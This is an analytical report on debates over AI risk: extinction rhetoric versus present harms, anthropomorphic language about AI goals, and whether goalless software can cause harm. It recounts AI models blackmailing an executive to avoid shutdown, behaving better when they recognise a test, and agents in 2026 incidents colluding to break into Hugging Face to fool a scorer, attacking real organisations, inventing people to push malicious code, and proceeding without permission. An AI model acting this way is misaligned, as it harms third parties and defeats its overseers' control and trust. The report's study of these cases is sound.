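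A short survey can't settle the matter, however. Participants gave their ratings after reading five headlines once, while critics worry about the effect of months of coverage. Most participants had probably heard about AI and extinction long before 2024, so the groups being compared likely differed only slightly in how much they had heard. Rating scales also let people rate every danger highly, but newspapers have limited space to cover them. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes stated the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

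No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, still relies on it, and concludes that it is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the most closely related later work, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They also argued that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. If they are right, extinction held too little public attention in 2025 to crowd out much else. However, some of them work for advocacy groups, and they wrote ten months before Coxon's resignation changed the news coverage.

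Public opinion in 2026 is at least consistent with the experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that around the time Coxon resigned, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about rising electricity rates, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed a data centre in their area. Those polls came too early to show any effect of the September coverage. Eight weeks into that coverage, more than half of voters in the midterm elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of these voters may have been thinking of extinction, but voters had clearly not forgotten about present-day AI.

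The press does not seem to have neglected present harms either, at least before 2026. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with the research papers in the MIT Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. The journalists gave more weight than the researchers to tangible harms to society, such as misinformation and damage to the economy and environment. The comparison does not show what editors would have printed if nobody had talked about extinction, and it ends before the heaviest coverage.

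### Did lawmakers stop acting?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers is more serious, because public concern about deepfakes achieves little if no law follows. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions. He argues that until about 2021, official documents on AI risk dealt with proven problems such as discrimination. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He doubts that AI executives planned this in secret, and thinks they noticed that the warnings worked.

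The dates fit less well than he suggests. The EU agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, after extinction had been in the news for most of a year, and the Act's longest list of duties concerns present uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The Commission did not propose postponing those duties until November 2025. It argued mainly that they were costly for European companies and that the technical standards were not ready, and it could have made the same proposal if nobody had mentioned extinction.

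*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at the same claim in America, where critics say that talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws about future AI. It offers a counterexample: in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes. Risto Uuk has an interest in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but anyone can check the example.

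Later events mostly support the same conclusion. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models. In California, Newsom signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. He also vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline or fire workers, saying it was too broad.

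Colorado is the best example of a retreat. Its 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 14 May 2026, before the law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had both sued over the original law.

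A critic could fairly say that Musk, who talks about extinction, was fighting a Colorado law against a present harm, discrimination. But his company fought it openly, in court. The state's legislators still had discrimination in mind, but they were under pressure from the company and the federal government, which both disliked the law.

American states enacted 131 of 1,134 AI bills in 2025, according to a technology trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nobody can say how many more would have passed without talk of extinction. It is also too early to judge the effect of events in autumn 2026, since most state legislatures do their work in the first half of the year and the new Congress does not meet until January.

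### Shared measures and real conflicts

Gebru and her co-authors agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media, but complained that the letter's fearmongering overshadowed these recommendations. Bristow and colleagues find wider agreement between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. Both groups blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies.

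Liability is the simplest example of a policy that can address both present harms and more extreme risks. A company that has to pay for harm it carelessly causes has a reason to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide and its agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, and legislators don't have to decide which is worse. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers can also help with both.

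A Utah bill, HB 286, combined precautions against catastrophe with protections for children. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan for their most powerful models, publish a child protection plan if they ran popular chatbots that children might use, and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, but that the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" in February 2026 and the bill died in the state Senate. The White House's opposition stopped both sets of measures.

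The overlap is limited because two measures with the same name can cover different things. An auditor who tests whether a model can hack a bank learns nothing about whether a landlord's screening software rejects black tenants. The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and much of the software behind wrongful arrests and unfair dismissals takes far fewer operations to train. A legislature that passed only such a law would not address most of the harms on Hanna and Bender's list.

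The priorities of people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction sometimes conflict directly. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, while someone who fears that terrorists will copy a dangerous model may want its design kept secret. Swoboda and colleagues give the more technical example that removing prejudice from training data may reduce bias but do little against a system that escapes human control, so a developer with a limited budget has to choose which problem to address. Research funding is also limited, although Bristow and colleagues note that the two groups disagree about whether existential risk gets the larger share.

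The clearest political conflict came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have been audited twice a year in exchange for a three-year freeze on state regulation of AI development. Unions and consumer groups objected, as did 203 state lawmakers, who expected the industry to use the freeze in court against state laws generally. People worried about catastrophe were also dissatisfied. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

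Their later FRONTIER Act would restrict states much less. It would still stop them from adding some duties for developers, but it would leave alone their laws protecting minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, proposed a similar division at a conference on 1 December. The federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states would keep their authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

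## Is it a mistake to say that software has goals or intentions?

The sceptics' remaining objection is to the language of the warnings, which they say treats a program as if it were a person.

### From ELIZA to "rogue" agents

The objection dates back almost to the first chatbot. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the result into a ready-made sentence. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Such reactions disturbed him, and he warned against the "reckless anthropomorphization of the computer", according to the Los Angeles Times.

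In 1976 Drew McDermott, who worked in AI himself, accused his colleagues of a similar mistake in his essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He argued that they were misleading themselves with the names they gave their own code, much as ELIZA's output had misled its users. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who labels the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to prove. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead, and then see whether he could persuade anyone that G0034 understood anything.

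Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived McDermott's phrase in 2021. She has also written in Science about what she calls "AI-as-mind" metaphors. NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language* points out that "neural network", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" itself are metaphors of this kind. In September 2026 Mitchell wrote about the news coverage of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Her essay, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, describes the story of rogue agents escaping their cages and forming a swarm that "schemes and colludes" as the latest in a long line of misleading metaphors.

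The choice of words affects what people infer. If a manager learns that an employee has been scheming, she can infer that he has had the plan in mind for some time, knows he is breaking the rules, and may try again in another job. These inferences usually work because people are alike. A program can produce the same sentences as a schemer without any of this being true, so anybody who calls it a schemer has made several predictions without testing them. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, makes a similar point about words such as "thinking" and "wanting", which bring in assumptions about sentience. She criticises an essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a civilisation engaged in a conspiracy.

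### Seymour's argument that goals are not causes

Richard Seymour's article in Jacobin gives the objection its most rigorous form. His argument has five steps:

1. A language model is a fixed mathematical function that runs whenever somebody uses it. It has no inner life and does not persist between uses.
2. When researchers say that it has a goal, they are summarising a pattern in its output. The summary may predict well in the situations they have tested.
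3. A summary of a pattern does not cause anything.
4. The theory that AI could escape human control needs goals that are causes, because it supposes that a model with an unintended goal will form further goals, such as avoiding shutdown.
5. The theory therefore starts with goals as observed patterns and ends, without justification, with goals as causes.

People say that water seeks the sea, and the phrase predicts fairly well where a stream will go, but nobody expects a dammed stream to look for a pump to get past the dam. Seymour thinks that a language model has no more of an internal goal than a thermostat or a motion detector, and that any goal it did have would only reflect its designers' purposes.

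### Does "the AI did it" excuse the company?

Other critics are less concerned with whether software can have intentions than with who is to blame. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by Eryk Salvaggio, argues that the word "rogue" hides a series of human decisions, since OpenAI had switched off the safeguards, set some tasks that no model had ever solved, and failed to watch what happened. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, says that the agents' behaviour in later incidents was unexpected but apparently not restricted. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), a scholar of technology law argues more generally that people who do not specify what software may do should expect it to try every option. Fortune (2026) calls the language of escape convenient for the companies, because humans seem less responsible if the public thinks the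 agents act on their own.

These critics are right that OpenAI was responsible, but its responsibility doesn't depend on whether its agents had goals. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software, asks readers to imagine that a group of overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face. Interns have intentions, and the company would still be to blame.

Air Canada tried to avoid liability by arguing, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him.

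The words could still affect public opinion. In a 2020 experiment, Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people who deserved credit or blame for art made with AI. When the researchers described the software as an agent instead of a tool, people held the artist who used it less responsible and the technologists who built it more responsible. OpenAI built and ran its agents, so the experiment does not show whether calling them "rogue" helps or hurts the company.

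### What the chimpanzee studies got wrong

The scientific version of the objection comes from safety researchers. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos, so they probably care about the dangers of AI.

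The best-known of the ape studies involved a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had his team teach Nim signs from American Sign Language. Terrace at first thought Nim was combining the signs into sentences, but he changed his mind after studying the videotapes. Nim often copied signs that his teacher had just made, and his sequences did not develop into longer sentences as a child's do. Nim's longest sequence had 16 signs and mostly repeated a few words asking for an orange.

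Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure of this research on three habits: attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and working without a theory of what would count as evidence. They see the same habits in work on scheming. An alarming transcript is easy to remember, and readers seldom learn how many dull ones the researchers discarded. Costa (2026) adds in *The Ghost in the Grammar* that anthropomorphism can affect the design of an experiment as well as its interpretation. A researcher who thinks of the model as a character with something to hide may write a test in which hiding it is the obvious response.

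The comparison is limited because Nim's signs had little effect beyond getting him an orange, so whether he had language was entirely a question of interpretation. If an agent copies a password file, the file has been copied whatever anyone calls the behaviour. Research on scheming also needs tests like the one that let Terrace succeed. He could tell the two explanations apart because a chimpanzee who had learned grammar should have produced longer and more varied sentences than one who was imitating his teachers.

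### The blackmail test

Anthropic's blackmail test is the most disputed example. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave AI models the job of managing email at a fictional company. The models' instructions usually told them to promote American competitiveness, and none told them to blackmail anyone. From the company's emails, a model could learn that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down at five that afternoon and was having an affair.

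Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 did so in only 9% and its o4-mini in 1%, although the researchers had to adapt the scenario for these two models because they often misunderstood the original. Blackmail nearly disappeared when the researchers removed both the planned shutdown and the conflict between the model's instructions and the company's new strategy. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its rate to 37%.

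Critics reply that the scenario steered the models towards blackmail. A few emails that mention both an affair and a deadline resemble the set-up of a thriller, and language models have learned from many thrillers. Lynch acknowledged that the team had revised the details until the models usually responded with blackmail. The researchers also admitted that they had left the models few other options and knew of no similar case in real use.

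The criticism is right that the figures do not estimate how often Claude blackmails people, just as a crash test does not estimate how often cars crash. But the test does show that safety training had failed to prevent blackmail in at least one situation, and the differences between models suggest that the plot alone did not determine the outcome. Summerfield and colleagues' complaint has less force against the control runs, which are better evidence than an anecdote.

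Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If the models were merely playing along with an obvious fiction, one might expect the opposite pattern. The result is only a correlation, since whatever made the model write "this is real" might also have made blackmail more likely.

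Later studies altered whether models appeared to recognise a test and measured the effect on their behaviour. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it did not. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it often wrote that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such remarks, misbehaviour increased in some tests. A good score may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test, and a contrived scenario can understate a problem as well as exaggerate it.

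### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, describes chatbots in a way that concedes a good deal to the critics. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), he, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compare a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. They use the game of twenty questions to show how this differs from having a mind of one's own. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model can say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well.

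On this account, Claude Opus 4 was playing an assistant facing shutdown, a kind of character that often fights back, and did not itself want to survive. That explains why the details of the story mattered so much, and it gives a reason to doubt that the same model would try to avoid shutdown in an unrelated task.

Shanahan and his co-authors warn, however, that a model playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person under threat, if it had access to email or a bank account. Kyle would receive the same message whether the model wanted to survive or was only playing a character that did.

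### A chess engine and a thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent decades studying when it makes sense to describe a machine as having beliefs and goals. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work from the laws of physics, and the design stance is to work from what the parts are supposed to do. The intentional stance is to assume that the thing has certain goals and beliefs, and to predict that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true.

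Suppose a player attacks a chess engine's queen with a bishop. A conventional engine goes through its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best one. Positions without a queen usually score badly, so the engine might move the queen away, capture the bishop or put a pawn in between. If the opponent prevents one of these, the engine chooses another. It will give up the queen if doing so forces checkmate.

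An opponent who assumes that a chess engine is trying to win can predict in seconds that it will save its queen, even though the engine has no wants or fears. Working this out from the code might mean checking millions of positions by hand, so an opponent who refused on principle to think about what the engine was trying to do would lose.

The intentional stance adds almost nothing when applied to a thermostat, because anyone can predict what a thermostat will do from its design. It switches the heater on when the sensor is too cold and off when the sensor is warm enough. If somebody opens a window, the heater runs for longer, which looks a little like persistence. But if the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps sending it the same signal, and if somebody puts a lamp beside the sensor, the room can freeze because the sensor stays warm.

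Dennett said that even a thermostat has very simple beliefs. Whether or not one agrees, Seymour's comparison with a thermostat favours his own argument, because a thermostat has a single response to a single measurement, while an AI agent that cannot install a program may download another, write its own or look for a password.

### Can a goal inside a program cause anything?

Seymour grants that the intentional stance can predict well but denies that it identifies causes. He is right that saying a program has a goal does not cause its behavior, just as calling glass brittle does not break it. But glass has a structure that makes it break, and a program that reliably reaches the same outcome must also contain something that makes it do so.

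Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) found such a mechanism in a small neural network that moved a simulated mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They identified 11 parts of the network that tracked where the cheese was. When they altered the activity of these parts without moving the cheese, they could often send the mouse somewhere else. The network's representation of its target was therefore one cause of the mouse's movements.

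The same network is also evidence against the claim that a program's goals can only be those of its designers. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the corner anyway, which nobody had wanted. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" had fitted the training equally well, and the network had learned some of each. This is also a reason for caution in ascribing goals to AI, since an observer who had seen only the training would not have known which description was right.

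A goal can also produce further goals without any desire. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and the results of its games. Nobody told it that a queen was worth more than a pawn. It learned to protect its queen because doing so usually helped it win, and to sacrifice the queen when that helped more. This doesn't settle whether similar reasoning would lead an advanced AI to seek power, but Seymour cannot rule that out by saying that goals in software never produce other goals.

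He has a better case about language models. A chess engine calculates a score for every position, but a language model in use has no obvious equivalent. The loss function that Seymour mentions, which measures the gap between the model's prediction and the right answer, is used only in training. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) found that most of the language models they tested pursued the goals they were given without making full use of their abilities, even in simple tasks such as building towers of blocks.

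Seymour's claim that a model does not persist over time is true of the model alone but less true of an agent. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, plays down agents as fairly simple programs built around a language model. But such a program can save a plan to a file and give it back to the model an hour later, so the plan lasts even though the model itself does not change. Salvaggio describes OpenAI's agents doing much the same with the names of files and folders, which served as notes for other copies of the model.

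### Definitions that mention only behaviour

Defining a goal by what a system does avoids the dispute about minds. William James suggested a test in 1890. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card placed in the way and never go around it, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon finds another way to reach her. In this report, a system is goal-directed if it changes its actions to get around obstacles and reach a particular outcome. The term does not imply feeling or awareness.

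Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2024, based on how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a given goal. Suppose that a program faces many chess positions in which exactly one of four moves saves its queen, and that it finds this move 90% of the time. An observer who assumes that it moves at random gives each move a probability of 0.25. One who assumes that it protects its queen can give the saving move 0.9 and each of the others about 0.033. In a simplified version of the measure, the average improvement is

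0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.033 / 0.25) ≈ 1.4

A program that moved at random would score 0, and one that always saved its queen would score 2.

Predictability alone doesn't show that a system has goals, because a working thermostat is also predictable. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) therefore defined agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects on the world. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner by mistake would keep cooling a cold room. If programmers changed a chess engine's rules so that losing the queen won the game, the engine would start trying to lose its queen.

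Researchers could apply this to the blackmail test by running the same scenario with emails that make clear Kyle has no power to stop the shutdown. If a model threatened him just as often, it would probably be following the plot of a familiar story. If it instead wrote to whoever could stop the shutdown, the evidence that it was pursuing an outcome would be much stronger.

### Which statements about goals survive?

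| Statement about an AI agent | What would support it | Does it survive the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| It was trying to get a high score | It switches to other methods of raising the score when one fails | Yes |
| It deceived its evaluators | Its false statements vary with what the evaluators could find out | Yes, as a description of behaviour |
| It has a lasting goal of its own | It works towards the same outcome in many unrelated settings, including ordinary use | Possibly, but one scenario is not enough |
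| It wanted to live, or was afraid | An accepted theory of which systems have feelings | No, because no such theory exists |
| It, and not the company, is to blame | A reason why the people who built and ran it could not have prevented the harm | No |

Some writers would rather avoid all of these statements. Notes from the Circus' *Depth, Not Kind* retells the Hugging Face break-in as a story about systems built to raise a score by whatever moves the rules left open, and argues that no step required anybody to want anything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios in *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that the agents "aren't humans", but that it was extremely hard to discuss the incident without such language. They can both be right, because it is fairly easy to remove the words "want" and "try" from an account of a past event, but much harder to predict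 what an agent will do next without asking what it is trying to achieve. An engineer who has to secure a test needs that prediction.

Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute over the break-in between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security specialists who see badly isolated software with too many privileges. The specialists' description is better supported, but it is compatible with the agents having been goal-directed, and poor isolation matters more if the software will look for a way out.

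Agents could still be a reason to worry even if they have no agency, contrary to an argument that the technology newsletter Platformer also came across. Melanie Mitchell's criticism is a good reason to distrust stories about resentful or frightened machines, and any forecast that relies on them. It does not undermine the forecast that an agent will keep looking for ways around a barrier, which researchers can test by putting a barrier in front of the agent.

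## Can software without feelings do serious harm on its own?

An agent that keeps looking for ways around a barrier can do damage whether or not it feels anything. Many of the people who warn about AI rely on this point and not on any theory of machine minds. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI agents are goal-directed, so they look for ways around obstacles.
2. People let these agents carry out many steps without approving each one.
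3. Some of the agents can break into computers.
4. People who set a task cannot list every action they would object to, and some of those actions would help to complete it.
5. Therefore an agent may break into a computer and do damage that nobody asked for.

None of the premises involves feelings, awareness or hostility, so proving that software lacks them does not refute the argument. A critic has to deny one of the premises instead. The second premise describes how people already use agents. Tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra largely support the third, at least for weakly defended targets. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

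The conclusion is modest, because "may" leaves open how often this will happen and how bad it will be. A company can also use the premises to choose precautions, such as having a person approve risky steps, withholding the software's hacking abilities from most users, or training agents to stop when a task turns out to be impossible.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in Science in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

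Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that AI could be dangerous without being conscious. In a 2014 essay for the website Edge, he wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a program that will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity, just as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to win. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change the prediction. Russell also argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

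Bruce Schneier, who was very suspicious of Anthropic's claims about Mythos, describes what AI agents did in the summer of 2026 as "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Genies in folk tales grant a wish as it was worded, even when the person obviously meant something else. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the agents have feelings.

### Worms that did damage without any goal

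Much simpler software has already caused serious damage. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, onto the internet. He wanted to demonstrate how poor the security was, and the worm deleted nothing. Before installing itself on a computer, it checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven.

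That was much too often, and copies piled up until the machines could do little but run them. A friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help much. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, though the figure began as a guess. The US General Accounting Office estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million.

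NotPetya was far worse. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released it through the updates of a Ukrainian tax program. It made computers unusable and spread by itself well beyond Ukraine. Its victims included Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company, and the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that the White House assessed the total damage at more than $10 billion.

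NotPetya's creators wanted to do damage, so it mainly shows how much harm mindless code can cause. The Morris worm is better evidence that code can cause harm nobody wanted, although on a much smaller scale.

Neither program was goal-directed. Each had a short list of methods for getting into a machine, and a machine that resisted all of them was safe. Administrators stopped Morris's worm within days by fixing the flaws it used. An agent can look for another method. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company closed a route on 5 and 6 July 2026 that its agents had used to reach the internet without permission, and the agents had found a new one by 8 July. Hugging Face recorded roughly 17,600 actions during the attack on its systems, and most of them failed, Fortune (2026) reports. In Hugging Face's view, the agents added speed in replacing failed approaches.

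Worms have one advantage over agents in that they run on the machines they infect. OpenAI's agents ran on computers OpenAI controlled, and the attack began to fade on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, a model has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at hacking, so it left out the filters that stop customers from using them to hack. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were unintentionally impossible.

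OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a message in a shared service that supplied the agents with software, and other agents found it. METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI to study what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

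The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. They then turned back to OpenAI and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

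The best evidence that the attack happened comes from the victim. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. By then the company had concluded that autonomous agents carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know whose they were. It found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have staged this as an advertisement.

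### What drove the agents

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they had the answer to every task and did not need Hugging Face to get the flags. But some had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. "Concluded" here describes what the agents wrote in their reasoning and did afterwards.

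Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand the scorer so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. The agents hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but agrees that the agents' theory about the scorer kept many of them going. That theory was wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have handed in the flags they had on the first evening without breaking into another company.

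Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the other agents. Little of what the agents did resembles a science fiction machine fighting for its life. Their reasoning contains outbursts such as "OH MY GOD!", but a model could have learned these from human writing, so they don't prove that the agents felt excitement. The servers were equally compromised whether or not the agents felt anything.

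In transcripts that the investigators read, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical and then joined it. This contradicts Fortune's earlier suggestion, in July, that the agents might not have regarded their work as cheating. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, paused, and carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the message board for at least four hours before it, more than 90% joined.

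The findings about motives are less secure than the fact of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which were so long that the investigators relied on AI models to read them, and they could not run the main model involved. They took no payment, and they state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about the text. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, also has the family tie to OpenAI's board described earlier. A commenter on the LessWrong version wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

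### Three more victims

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in total. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the tests.

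The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026.
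- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the application was real.

Three organisations suffered break-ins because a model was doing its assigned job under a wrong assumption about where it was. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is reassuring for anybody who fears that Claude has secret plans, but the argument from autonomy doesn't depend on such plans.

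This account comes mostly from Anthropic. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, so they could hardly have contradicted it. Anthropic has a commercial reason to blame the test rather than the model, though it also published facts that weaken its case, such as the behaviour of Opus 4.7. Anthropic said METR would review the transcripts.

### The British tests

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of the institute's test systems. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

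In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a project maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real harm from any of the 19 actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

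AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which means none of them escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks to attack and several systems that were out of bounds. But they did not include an order to leave real people alone, which AISI had thought unnecessary for models with safety training.

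AISI's account deserves more trust than the companies' because AISI is a public body with no model to sell and was reporting its own mistake. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that the people were real.

The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations where it could not reach anyone, and Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In independent tests, Astra also invented identities and sometimes went ahead after asking for permission and not receiving it, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

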